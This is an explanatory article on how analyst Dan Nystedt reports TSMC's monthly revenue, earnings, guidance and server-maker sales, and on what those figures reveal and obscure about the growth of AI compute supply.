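# Dan Nystedt's tracking of TSMC revenue, earnings and capital spending as signals of AI compute supply

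## Who is Dan Nystedt, and which TSMC figures does he follow?

Dan Nystedt is a financial analyst in Taipei who posts the sales, earnings and investment plans of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) on the social network X, usually within hours of their release. TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It makes most of the advanced AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. Nobody publishes a count of those chips as they leave the factory, but TSMC publishes its revenue every month, and many people read it as early evidence of how fast the world's AI computing power, or compute, is growing.

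Nystedt, who posts as @dnystedt, is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments. insideHPC's *@HPCpodcast*, which interviewed him in November 2025, introduced him as a former journalist who lives in Taiwan and is fluent in Chinese. IT World Canada's author page, *Dan Nystedt*, lists stories he reported on Intel's decision to drop the "Intel Inside" slogan and Samsung's guilty plea in an American price-fixing case. TriOrient is a private institutional investor that has worked in Asian markets since 2010, according to Bergström (2025), in *Meet Chris Cottorone of TriOrient Investments*, an interview with the firm's president. Nystedt's X profile disclaims investment advice. Anyone can look up the revenue figures he posts, but because his employer invests in the region he writes about, there is reason to keep those figures separate from his comments on them.

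### From chip design to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia design AI accelerators and sell them under their own names, but own no chip factories. They send their designs to TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into chips. *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026), a Korean news report on TSMC's October sales, describes the same division of labour for Nvidia and Apple.

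The processor then needs advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips in one unit. Most AI accelerators depend on CoWoS, TSMC's main process for this step. The memory comes from other manufacturers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the packaged units on boards, add power, cooling and networking, and ship complete systems to the cloud companies and AI laboratories that run data centres. A shortage of memory, packaging, servers or electricity can delay the use of finished processors, even after TSMC has sold them.

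TSMC's largest customers are all American, but TechSoda, a newsletter on Asian technology, estimated from TSMC's 2024 annual report that more than two-thirds of their business goes through contract manufacturers in Taiwan. Nystedt also adds up the monthly sales of six of these manufacturers (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Inventec, Wiwynn and Gigabyte), which he calls the "Big 6".

TSMC is near the start of the chain, so its revenue is an early signal, but a mixed one. In that annual report, TSMC counted 522 customers and 11,878 products for 2024. It wrote that the foundry business moves closely with the health of all its major markets, including smartphones, cars, consumer electronics and high-performance computing. Monthly revenue can therefore rise because of orders for iPhone processors as well as Nvidia chips.

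### The reporting calendar

TSMC publishes monthly revenue because Taiwanese law requires it. Article 36 of the amended Securities and Exchange Act, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office as *證券交易法* (2012), requires companies with publicly issued shares to publish and file each month's operating results by the 10th of the next month. They must also publish and file quarterly accounts, reviewed by an outside accountant, within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, and audited annual accounts within three months of the end of the year. Taipei City Government's *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013) defines the monthly figure as consolidated operating revenue, meaning the combined sales of the company and its subsidiaries. Companies enter it in the Market Observation Post System, a public online database.

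In practice, the release date varies slightly. TSMC published its September 2026 sales on 8 October, but Taiwan News reported that its June sales came out on a Monday, which was 13 July. Quartz (2026) noted that the June figure came with no commentary or outlook. The running table on TSMC's website gives only the month, the revenue in Taiwan dollars and the growth from the same month of the previous year. It doesn't include profit, a breakdown by product or customers' names.

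Outsiders wait for TSMC's quarterly results to learn those details, or as much of them as the company discloses. TSMC presents the results in the middle of the month after the quarter ends, on a call where its executives also take questions from analysts. The executives give guidance, which is the range a company publishes in advance for its revenue, margins or spending. They also give the plan for capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on factories and equipment, which adds capacity only years later.

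| Date in 2026 | Release | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | September revenue | NT$511.9 billion, completing a third-quarter total of NT$1,494.2 billion |
| 15 October | Third-quarter results and call | Net profit of NT$763.1 billion; fourth-quarter revenue guidance of US$52.3–54.3 billion; 2026 capex of US$60–64 billion |
| 10 November | October revenue | NT$586.9 billion |

By 8 October, anyone could add three monthly figures and know the quarter's revenue a week before the call. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, compared the sum with the forecasts of 19 analysts and found it about 2.3% higher. The call would still provide profit, the outlook and a sense of management's tone. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who thought the revenue forecast mattered less than TSMC's growing openness about its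 bargaining power over customers.

Readers can start checking the guidance against the next monthly release. At TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar, the middle of the fourth-quarter range is about NT$1,695 billion, and October revenue was just over a third of that. To reach the top of the range, TSMC would need to average about NT$570 billion in November and December, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*.

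Currency complicates such sums, because TSMC reports monthly revenue in Taiwan dollars but sets its revenue guidance in US dollars. After TSMC published its December 2024 figure, DatacenterDynamics put October–December revenue at about US$26.3 billion. It warned that this total added monthly sales without adjusting for exchange rates, so it was not the official fourth-quarter revenue. The article put full-year revenue at roughly US$88 billion, while Nystedt later used US$90.08 billion.

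Most chip companies outside Taiwan report only once a quarter, and some report late. TSMC's sales for December 2023 were due by 10 January 2024, while Nvidia did not report on the same period until 21 February. Research on the Taiwanese stock market suggests that monthly revenue figures are informative. Shen (2015), in *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, examined 18,782 announcements from 2013 and 2014 and found that share prices rose on good news and fell more sharply on bad news. 陳, 劉 and 蕭 (2022), in *Unexpected Monthly Revenue in the Taiwan Stock Market*, found that surprises in monthly revenue helped predict later earnings growth and share returns, and explained some of the returns that quarterly surprises did not.

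陳 and colleagues also found that institutional investors added to their holdings before good announcements and cut them before bad ones, so the figure may surprise professionals less than it surprises the public. Both studies cover the whole market and measure financial outcomes, and neither tests whether a foundry's sales track the supply of compute.

### What a post contains

Copies on other sites show that Nystedt's posts on these releases follow a pattern. AI Gossip (2025), an account on the investing platform Longport, copied his August 2025 post on July sales in full. The post gives revenue of NT$323.17 billion, up 25.8% on the year and 22.5% on the month, and adds that this was TSMC's best month since its record in April. It is numbered 1/3, as the first in a thread, and ends with the stock tickers of TSMC and five chip designers: Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. His March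 2026 post on February sales, which AI Gossip (2026) copied, follows the same format and gives a 22.2% rise on the year and a 20.8% fall from January.

The Taiwan-dollar amounts and growth rates in both posts match TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue* (2025) and *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), but one of the US-dollar conversions looks wrong. The August 2025 post gives July's sales as US$9.37 billion, which implies a rate of about NT$34.5 to the US dollar. The actual rate was close to 30, which would put July's sales at nearly US$11 billion. The March 2026 conversion, at about NT$31.6, is in line with the rates TSMC used that year. The Taiwan-dollar figures are therefore better for tracing growth through his posts.

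In the March post, Nystedt also attributes the growth to "continued strong demand for AI chip production", an explanation that does not appear in TSMC's table. His interpretation may well be right, but the monthly figure alone cannot support it because TSMC does not separate AI revenue from the rest of the total.

His other threads summarise reports from Taiwan's Chinese-language press on topics such as factory plans, packaging capacity and orders. These summaries are probably his most useful work for readers who don't know Chinese, but they are harder to check than revenue figures. Their accuracy depends on the original newspaper reports, and supply-chain stories often rely on unnamed sources.

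### The yearly ranking of chipmakers

Nystedt's most widely repeated posts rank chipmakers by annual revenue. On 4 February 2024 he wrote that TSMC had become the largest semiconductor maker for the first time, with 2023 revenue of US$69.30 billion against Intel's US$54.23 billion. Samsung's chip division came third with US$50.99 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC earns $69.3 billion in 2023 becoming world's largest semiconductor company* reproduced the post. For 2024 he reported US$90.08 billion for TSMC and US$84.50 billion for Samsung's chip division.

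The ranking compares unlike revenue figures. It uses calendar years, so the periods match, but TweakTown's *Analyst* pointed out that it counts all of a company's revenue, including income from sources other than making chips. It includes all of Intel but only one division of Samsung. Intel and Samsung mostly sell their own chips, while TSMC's revenue comes mainly from making chips for other companies. The price of an Nvidia accelerator already includes Nvidia's payment to TSMC, so adding the two companies' sales counts that payment twice.

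Other rankings for 2023 use different methods and put different companies first. The research firm TechInsights also ranked TSMC first, at US$69.3 billion, in a list that includes foundries. DIGITIMES explained that this list should not be read as a ranking of market shares. A list of semiconductor vendors in HotHardware's *Intel Is The Top Chip Company Again* put Intel first, with US$48.7 billion.

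The two approaches both rank Nvidia first for 2024 but disagree on its revenue. TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025) put it at US$115.6 billion. The consultancy Gartner put it at US$76.7 billion and left TSMC out of its top ten, according to the table in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor revenue grew 21% in 2025, Nvida leads the market* (2026). In 2025, according to Gartner (2026), Nvidia became the first vendor to pass US$100 billion, a year later than in TechInsights' figures. The Evertiq table gives Samsung US$65.7 billion for 2024, almost US$19 billion less than Nystedt does, probably in part because Samsung's division also works as a foundry for other companies. Nystedt's claim for 2024 holds only because he compares companies that run their own factories, which excludes Nvidia.

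TSMC took first place in 2023 because the chip revenue of Samsung, the previous leader, fell much further than TSMC's, not because of the AI boom. TSMC's own sales fell by 9% that year, which DIGITIMES blamed on weak demand and full inventories in phones, personal computers and data-centre servers.

### Who repeats the figures

The technology trade press quickly picked up the 2023 ranking. Evertiq's *TSMC is now the world's largest chip maker by revenue* called Nystedt an influential analyst. TechPowerUp (2024) credited his post "via Tom's Hardware", a larger hardware site, and TweakTown also took the story from Tom's Hardware. Several of these articles therefore rely on the same post, relayed by the same site, so the number of articles does not confirm the figures.

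Some of them introduced errors when repeating his figures. In *TSMC Overtakes Intel and Samsung to Become World's Largest Semiconductor Maker*, AleksandarK attributed to Nystedt revenues of US$63 billion for Intel and US$58 billion for Samsung, each at least US$7 billion too high. TweakTown said that NEC overtook Intel in 2017. Evertiq correctly reported that Intel took the lead from NEC in 1992 and lost it to Samsung in 2017.

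Nystedt plays a smaller part outside the trade press. General news reporters can work from TSMC's own numbers and quote other analysts. Quartz's report on the June 2026 sales quoted Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who described TSMC as sold out of the production process that the leading AI chips use. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) reported that analysts credited AI demand and rising smartphone-related orders for the September sales.

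## What do TSMC's monthly sales show about AI chip demand, and what do they hide?

In 爱集微's *Dan Nystedt:半导体行业低迷将持续整个2023年*, a January 2023 interview on a Chinese chip-news site, Nystedt forecast that the semiconductor downturn would last all year, with no rebound in the second half. He reasoned that households had bought phones, laptops and televisions during the pandemic, and most could wait before buying again. He thought the slump might resemble the one that followed the dot-com crash of 2000, but he hedged, saying "Ask me again in June." All of his reasons concerned consumer devices, and AI does not come up in the interview.

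TSMC's sales for 2023 as a whole support his view. TSMC's *2023 Monthly Revenue* gives a total of NT$2,161.7 billion, down 4.5% from 2022, with sales below the previous year's level in nine of the twelve months. It is harder to judge whether he was right to rule out a rebound in the second half. Sales from July to December were 18.5% higher than in the first six months, but the second half is often stronger, partly because of new phones, and TSMC's *2022 Monthly Revenue* shows a larger rise of 20.8% between the halves of that year. Sales in the second half of 2023 were also 5.4% lower than a year earlier.

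TSMC's wafer shipments fell more than its sales in 2023. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) shows shipments dropping 21%, from 15.3 million wafers in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023, while higher revenue per wafer limited the fall in sales. Chief executive C.C. Wei told investors in July 2023 that demand was weaker in almost every sector except AI chips, according to Clarke's *TSMC reports a rare year of sales contraction*. Anyone who followed only the monthly sales total would have seen the overall decline but missed the start of the AI boom.

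### Growth since 2023

From 2024 onwards the total rose quickly. The latest published month is October 2026, when sales reached a record NT$586.9 billion.

| Period | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Growth in Taiwan dollars | Growth in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,161.7 | −4.5% | about −9% |
| 2024 | 2,894.3 | 33.9% | about 30% |
| 2025 | 3,809.1 | 31.6% | 35.9% |
| January–October 2026 | 4,485.6 | 43.3% | about 44% (TSMC's full-year forecast) |

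TSMC's sales growth slowed slightly between 2024 and 2025 when measured in Taiwan dollars, but sped up when measured in US dollars. TSMC's customers pay mostly in US dollars, so the same chips bring in fewer Taiwan dollars when the Taiwan dollar strengthens.

The exchange rate's effect is even clearer in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, where it accounts for nearly all of the apparent acceleration in sales growth. In Taiwan dollars, growth rose from 30.3% in July–September 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 50.9% a year later. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that growth in US dollars was almost the same in both quarters, at 40.8% and 41.2%.

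A real acceleration may have followed. The midpoint of TSMC's guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies 58% growth in US dollars, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). Nystedt's monthly posts lead with growth in Taiwan dollars, as TSMC's own monthly table does, so readers have to correct for exchange rates before comparing growth between years.

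### Adding up a quarter before TSMC reports it

Once the third month of a quarter is out, Nystedt adds the three figures together. In January 2026 Nystedt (2026) put revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 at NT$1.05 trillion and explained that TSMC had not announced the figure. The sum, in billions of Taiwan dollars, is:

367.473 + 343.614 + 335.003 = 1,046.090

TSMC (2026) reported NT$1,046.09 billion six days later, so the method gave the right answer in Taiwan dollars. Nystedt's US-dollar figure was less accurate, at US$34.19 billion compared with the US$33.73 billion TSMC reported.

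His figure implies a rate of NT$30.6 to the US dollar, which TSMC assumed in its guidance for the quarter in its *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Nystedt (2025) converted November's sales at the same rate in December, so he seems to have used it throughout. But the Taiwan dollar weakened after TSMC gave that guidance, and the company's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the actual rate for the quarter as NT$31.01.

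Nystedt described the result as "beating the top end of guidance", which was US$33.4 billion. TSMC beat that by US$0.79 billion on his figure but by only US$0.33 billion on its own, so currency accounts for almost three-fifths of the beat he reported. He was right that sales exceeded the guidance, but they did so by 1%, not 2.4%. His post made the comparison in Taiwan dollars, but the problem remains because he had to convert the guidance at the same assumed rate.

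In the next quarter the method worked in both currencies. In April Nystedt (2026) added TSMC's January, February and March sales to get NT$1.134 trillion, which he converted to US$35.9 billion, again using the guidance rate, this time NT$31.6 to the dollar. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the same dollar figure, and the actual exchange rate was almost identical to the guidance rate.

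News organisations make the same calculation, with the same risk. TelecomLead's *Semiconductor Major TSMC Reports 4.5% Dip in Annual Revenue for 2023* gives a Reuters estimate of US$20.10 billion for the last quarter of 2023, but TSMC (2024) later reported US$19.62 billion. Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) gives a figure for the third quarter of 2026 that was within US$10 million of the official result.

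The exchange rate in TSMC's guidance may also explain why Nystedt (2025) converted July 2025 sales incorrectly. TSMC had assumed NT$29 to the US dollar for that quarter. Multiplying NT$323.17 billion by 0.029, instead of dividing it by 29, gives his figure of US$9.37 billion.

Revenue above guidance is also weaker evidence of surprising demand than it seems, because TSMC reached or passed the top of its guidance in every quarter from the third of 2025 to the third of 2026. The margin was larger than usual in the last of these quarters, and exchange rates explain almost none of it. 黃 (2026), in *台積電營收開獎！9月營收5,118億、年增逾54% 超越Q3財測高標*, calculated that sales were 1.95% above the top of the range in Taiwan dollars, and in US dollars the margin was 2.0%.

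### AI chips or phones?

Nystedt credited both record quarters to demand for AI chips. TSMC's quarterly breakdown by product type, published about a week after his posts, allows a rough check of that claim.

The sales breakdown for the first quarter of 2026 supports him. Sales in TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) category, which includes AI accelerators, other processors and networking chips, rose 20% from the previous quarter, while smartphone sales fell 11%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, however, HPC sales rose 4% from the previous quarter and smartphone sales rose 11%, so phones supplied more than half of the increase that made the quarter a record. Over the whole of 2025, HPC sales grew 48% and smartphone sales 11%. AI therefore explains TSMC's growth over the year well, but it did not necessarily drive each new record.

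The same doubt applies to the October 2026 record. 黃 attributed it to Apple's orders for new iPhones as well as to AI chips. The analysts in EconoTimes pointed to AI and to shipments from TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometer, which makes chips for both phones and data centres.

### Why a single month misleads

TSMC's monthly growth rates swing much more than its business does. The table compares each month of 2026, the latest three months combined, and the year to date with the same periods in 2025.

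| Month of 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Growth, single month | Growth, latest three months | Growth, year to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.3 | 36.8% | 27.4% | 36.8% |
| February | 317.7 | 22.2% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| March | 415.2 | 45.2% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| April | 410.7 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 29.9% |
| May | 417.0 | 30.1% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| June | 442.7 | 67.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| July | 467.6 | 44.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
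| August | 514.8 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| September | 511.9 | 54.6% | 50.9% | 41.1% |
| October | 586.9 | 59.7% | 56.0% | 43.3% |

Year-on-year growth in TSMC's monthly sales depends heavily on how strong the same month was a year earlier. Sales rose by less than 8% between April and June 2026, but the year-on-year growth rate rose from 17.5% to 67.9%. April 2025 had been a record month, which made growth in April 2026 look weak, while sales in June 2025 had fallen 17.7% from May, which made growth in June 2026 look very strong. October 2025 was TSMC's best month up to then, but TSMC (2025) reported year-on-year growth of only 16.9%, because October 2024 had also been exceptionally strong. Growth for the first ten months of 2025 was 33.8%.

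TSMC's sales in February 2026 were 20.8% lower than in January, a fall that Nystedt (2026) reported without explaining. On the same day, SemiAnalysis analyst Sravan Kundojjala wrote that February is typically the weakest month and an unreliable guide to the year because of Lunar New Year (Kundojjala, 2026). February is also shorter than January, and sales per calendar day fell by 12.4%. The holiday cannot be the whole explanation, since it began in January in both 2023 and 2025 and February sales still fell, by 18.4% and 11.3%. Comparing February with the previous February removes the effect of the short month, but the holiday moves between January and February, so it is safer to compare the two months' combined sales with those of the year before.

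TSMC's monthly sales also vary with the timing of shipments. In nine of the fifteen quarters from January 2023 to September 2026, sales were highest in the first month. Multiplying October 2023's sales by three would have overestimated that quarter's sales by about 17%.

TSMC's sales hit a monthly record in October 2026, with growth of almost 60%, but the quarter may still only meet expectations. October brought in 35.1% of fourth-quarter sales in 2025, and a larger share in each of the two years before. If the 2025 share held, sales for the fourth quarter of 2026 would be about NT$1,670 billion, close to the bottom of TSMC's guidance range. Sales could still exceed the range, because in each of the first three quarters of 2026 they were highest in the second or third month.

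Three-month growth is the most useful column for spotting a change in pace. It smooths out shipment timing and most of the holiday effect, and it showed the stronger summer sales well before the year-to-date rate, which still includes the slower spring months. But it needs correcting for exchange-rate changes.

### TSMC's forecasts for 2026

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth in US dollars three times. In January it expected growth of close to 30%, and in April more than 30%. In July, Wei raised the forecast to slightly above 40% in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported the third increase, in October. The first and last forecasts differ by about US$17 billion in sales.

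The January forecast looked cautious even then. On the same call, TSMC guided to first-quarter growth of about 38%, so its full-year forecast implied a drop to about 28% over the other three quarters. The monthly figures were only a mixed signal that the forecast was too low. Year-to-date growth was 30% through April and through May, in line with the forecast. It reached 35.6% only with the June figure, which TSMC published three days before raising the forecast to above 40%.

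These revisions, like TSMC's monthly sales, track supply more closely than demand for AI chips. Wei described AI demand as extremely robust on both the April and the July calls, but he also told analysts in April that supply was very tight while demand kept increasing. A company in that position can sell only what it can make, so its revenue depends on how much its factories produce and what it charges. TSMC told investors in July that it was converting equipment from an older process and getting more wafers out of its existing factories. Its monthly sales leave out unmet orders, which makes them more useful for estimating how much compute is being built.

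### The server makers

Nystedt's second monthly series tracks the combined sales of the Big 6 server makers, which are further down the supply chain. He put their sales at NT$1.163 trillion in May 2025. Nystedt (2025) gave NT$1.11 trillion for August, up 24.8% on the year. Sales then rose to NT$1.399 trillion in September and a record NT$1.50 trillion in November, up 45.4%, which Nystedt (2025) linked to growing shipments of servers built around Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

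Comparing TSMC's monthly sales with the server makers' can help show whether something is holding up processors after TSMC sells them. If TSMC's sales kept rising while server sales stayed flat, chips might be piling up in between. Between August and November 2025, however, the server makers' sales rose by 35% and TSMC's by only 2%. That would fit a delay of some months between making a chip and shipping the server that contains it, but three months of data are too few to measure the delay or rule out other causes.

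One of those causes is that the six companies sell much more than AI servers. Foxconn, the largest, also assembles iPhones, and new models come out in autumn. Others make laptops and ordinary servers. Year-on-year growth removes some of the seasonal pattern, but it doesn't separate AI server sales from phone sales. Adding the six companies' revenue also counts some sales twice, because Wistron's consolidated revenue already includes that of its subsidiary Wiwynn.

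Changes in chip prices also make server makers' revenue harder to interpret. Suppose a server maker buys US$3 million worth of Nvidia chips, adds US$300,000 for its own parts and work, and sells the system for US$3.3 million. If Nvidia raises its prices by 10% and the server maker passes on the cost, its revenue rises by 9% without it building any more servers. If the customer buys the chips and supplies them directly, the server maker may record only the US$300,000. A change in who pays for the chips can therefore greatly change the Big 6 total even if the number of servers stays the same.

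Tariffs can also shift sales from one month to another. Nystedt warned that customers had moved some orders forward to avoid American tariffs, which may help explain why TSMC's sales were lower in August 2025 than in May. The autumn figures came after that dip, so they are better evidence of lasting growth than the spring figures, which early orders may have raised.

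## How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI chips, and how does that translate into compute?

In a January 2025 thread, Nystedt reported that TSMC's revenue in US dollars for the fourth quarter of 2024 rose 37% from a year earlier, while wafer shipments rose 15.6%. Revenue per wafer therefore rose about 18% (1.37 divided by 1.156). This increase accounted for more than half of the revenue growth, and higher shipments accounted for the rest.

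On the call that accompanied those results, TSMC said AI accelerators had brought in close to a "mid-teens" percentage of its revenue in 2024, after more than tripling during the year. TSMC gave no dollar amount, but 15% of the year's US$90 billion is about US$13.5 billion. Each percentage point above or below 15% changes that estimate by US$0.9 billion.

### What TSMC counts as AI revenue

TSMC defines AI accelerators as the GPUs, custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers used for AI training and inference (running a trained model for users) in data centres. The GPUs are mostly Nvidia's and AMD's, and the custom chips include Google's TPUs. The controllers are logic chips that manage the stacks of memory beside the processor, but the definition excludes the memory itself.

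The definition excludes AI chips in phones and laptops, networking chips, and the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that work alongside accelerators in a server. Wei said again in October 2026 that it excludes server CPUs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

TSMC's HPC category includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so its share of revenue is larger than the AI share. Readers often confuse the two because TSMC publishes the HPC share every quarter. HPC made up 55% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 66% in the second quarter of 2026. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the October call, puts the third-quarter share at 68%. TSMC put the AI accelerator share for 2025 in the high teens, so using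 the HPC figure for that year would overstate AI revenue about threefold.

HPC supplied nearly all of TSMC's revenue growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026. HPC revenue was US$18.87 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Next Platform's *TSMC Is Running Ahead Of Forecasts On AI Growth*, and its 68% share a year later comes to about US$31.8 billion. TSMC's total quarterly revenue grew by US$13.6 billion over the same period. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the HPC growth came from accelerators.

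That question has become harder to answer since AI companies began to sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using other software. Agents need more ordinary processing from CPUs, and Wei described a "resurgence in the role of CPUs in AI data centers" on TSMC's July 2026 call. He declined an analyst's request to split the expected growth between CPUs and accelerators, but said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers to balance the two. CPUs sold for AI data centres count towards TSMC's HPC revenue but not its accelerator revenue, so the narrower measure now misses a growing part of what AI companies buy.

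### The disclosures, call by call

TSMC first gave AI's share of its revenue in July 2023, on its second-quarter earnings call, when it said that server AI processors made up about 6%. That definition included CPUs that did AI work, so the figure is not strictly comparable with later ones, but it fits them reasonably well. Six percent of 2023 revenue is about US$4.2 billion, and the later figure of US$13.5 billion is 3.2 times as much.

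| Call | AI share of revenue | Forecast growth in AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 6% | close to 50% a year for five years |
| January 2025 | close to mid-teens, for 2024 | doubling in 2025; mid-40s per cent a year, 2024–2029 |
| October 2025 | none given | "a little bit better" than the mid-40s |
| January 2026 | high teens, for 2025 | mid-to-high 50s per cent a year, 2024–2029 |
| July 2026 | none given | no number, but stronger than before |
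| October 2026 | none given | "probably will be higher" than the mid-to-high 50s |

In 2023, TSMC expected AI processors to reach a low-teens percentage of its revenue in five years, but they passed that level in 2024.

The forecast that AI accelerator revenue would double in 2025 seems to have been too high. TSMC's total revenue that year was about US$122 billion. If AI accelerators made up 18% of it, they brought in US$22 billion, roughly 63% more than in 2024. Depending on the exact shares behind "mid-teens" and "high teens", growth could have been anywhere from about 55% to 85%, but a doubling is unlikely. It would have required AI accelerators to reach 22% of revenue in 2025 if their 2024 share was 15%, or almost 21% if it was 14%.

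American limits on Nvidia's sales to China may explain part of the shortfall. But TrendForce (2025) reported that on the October 2025 call, Wei still expected to reach or perhaps exceed the mid-40s rate in the longer forecast, even with little access to the Chinese market.

Outside estimates can be even less accurate. The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-centre hardware, models TSMC's AI revenue from the little that the company discloses. In October 2025 it estimated third-quarter AI revenue at US$10.16 billion, or 53.9% of HPC revenue, and forecast US$36.63 billion for the year, two-thirds more than the US$22 billion implied by the share of revenue that TSMC itself attributes to AI. The model also put 2024 AI revenue at only US$9.1 billion, so it greatly overstated the growth between the two years.

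### What the five-year forecast implies

In January 2026 TSMC raised its five-year forecast to the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year, as MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records. The step from the mid-40s looks modest until it compounds:

1.45⁵ ≈ 6.4  
1.55⁵ ≈ 8.9

The lower rate would take AI revenue from US$13.5 billion in 2024 to about US$87 billion in 2029. The higher rate would take it to about US$120 billion, close to TSMC's entire revenue in 2025. Given how much AI revenue grew in 2025, it would need to rise by about 53% a year from 2025 to 2029 to reach US$120 billion.

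The Next Platform's estimate of US$85.5 billion for 2029 is close to the US$87 billion above only because two errors offset each other. Its 2024 figure was too low, but it multiplied that figure by 9.4, which is roughly six years of growth at 45%. There are only five years of growth from 2024 to 2029.

In July 2026 an analyst asked whether TSMC would raise the growth rate again. Wei answered that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" and that he could not give a number because it kept increasing. In October he said the January figure would probably prove too low. Since neither answer gives outsiders a number to use, AI accelerators' share of 2026 revenue will be a better guide, if TSMC publishes it in January 2027 as it did in the two previous years. At 57% growth, AI accelerators would bring in about US$35 billion in 2026, or a fifth of the revenue TSMC now expects. A share well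 above a fifth would support Wei's view that growth is exceeding the January figure.

### From dollars to compute

Nystedt reports TSMC's revenue and shipments. It was other people who took the further step of turning them into estimates of computing power. The step rests on a simple identity, in which each term is a multiple of the year before:

growth in compute = growth in AI revenue × change in compute per dollar paid to TSMC

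If TSMC's AI revenue grows by a factor of 1.6 and each dollar buys 1.25 times as much computing power, compute doubles. TSMC reports a figure close to its AI revenue growth once a year, but nobody reports the change in computing power per dollar, which depends on several factors.

A higher wafer price raises TSMC's revenue without adding any compute. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC sets prices by market segment, customer and place of production, and charges different prices for wafers from its American and Taiwanese factories, according to *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026). The American wafers are probably more expensive, because TSMC's costs are higher abroad. If so, moving an Nvidia order from Taiwan to Arizona would raise AI revenue without changing the number of chips.

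Revenue per wafer is a poor measure of these prices. The Next Platform calculated it at US$8,102 for the third quarter of 2025, 59.2% more than three years earlier. Part of the increase comes from a shift to newer processes, whose wafers cost more and hold more transistors. The average also covers phone chips and old processes, and the revenue includes payments for packaging. The increase does show how little of TSMC's growth comes from volume. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that the company said in October 2026 that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year.

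**Chip design.** New accelerators can do more work with the same area of silicon, but the gain is often smaller than the advertised speedup. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has one large processor die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its successor, the B200, has two dies of about the same size, made on an improved version of the same TSMC process. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion. The B200 is therefore 2.3 times as fast, but each of its dies is only 14% faster than the H100's. If TSMC charged the same for each die, compute per dollar would rise by 14%.

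**Number formats.** The comparison between the H100 and the B200 depends heavily on the number format, so an estimate of compute growth means little unless it names the format. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more calculations per second but makes each one less precise. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion operations per second in 8 bits, its shortest format, and the B200 at about 9,000 trillion in 4 bits. By that comparison, the B200 is 4.5 times as fast, or 2.3 times per die. Many models run well at 4 bits, particularly for inference, but training usually needs more precision.

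The table applies these cases to the 2025 growth in AI revenue implied by AI's share of TSMC's revenue. It is illustrative, since it assumes that all AI revenue moved from H100s to B200s within one year and that the price of a die changed only in the first row.

| Change in compute per dollar paid to TSMC | Growth in compute if AI revenue grows 1.6 times |
|---|---|
| Falls 10%, because prices rise and designs stay the same | 1.4 times |
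| No change | 1.6 times |
| Rises 14% (B200 against H100, both at 16 bits) | 1.8 times |
| Rises 2.3 times (B200 at 4 bits against H100 at 8 bits) | 3.6 times |

TSMC earns money from packaging as well as from wafers, and larger accelerators need larger and more expensive packages. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. Such a switch would distort the conversion from revenue to compute, because TSMC would be paid only for the wafers in accelerators that Intel packaged, and its revenue per chip would fall even though the chips did the same work.

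An accelerator spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, so more or faster memory can raise its useful output, especially in inference. TSMC's AI revenue doesn't include that memory, because the money for it goes to memory makers. When memory prices rise, as they did in 2026, a cloud company with a fixed budget can buy fewer complete systems.

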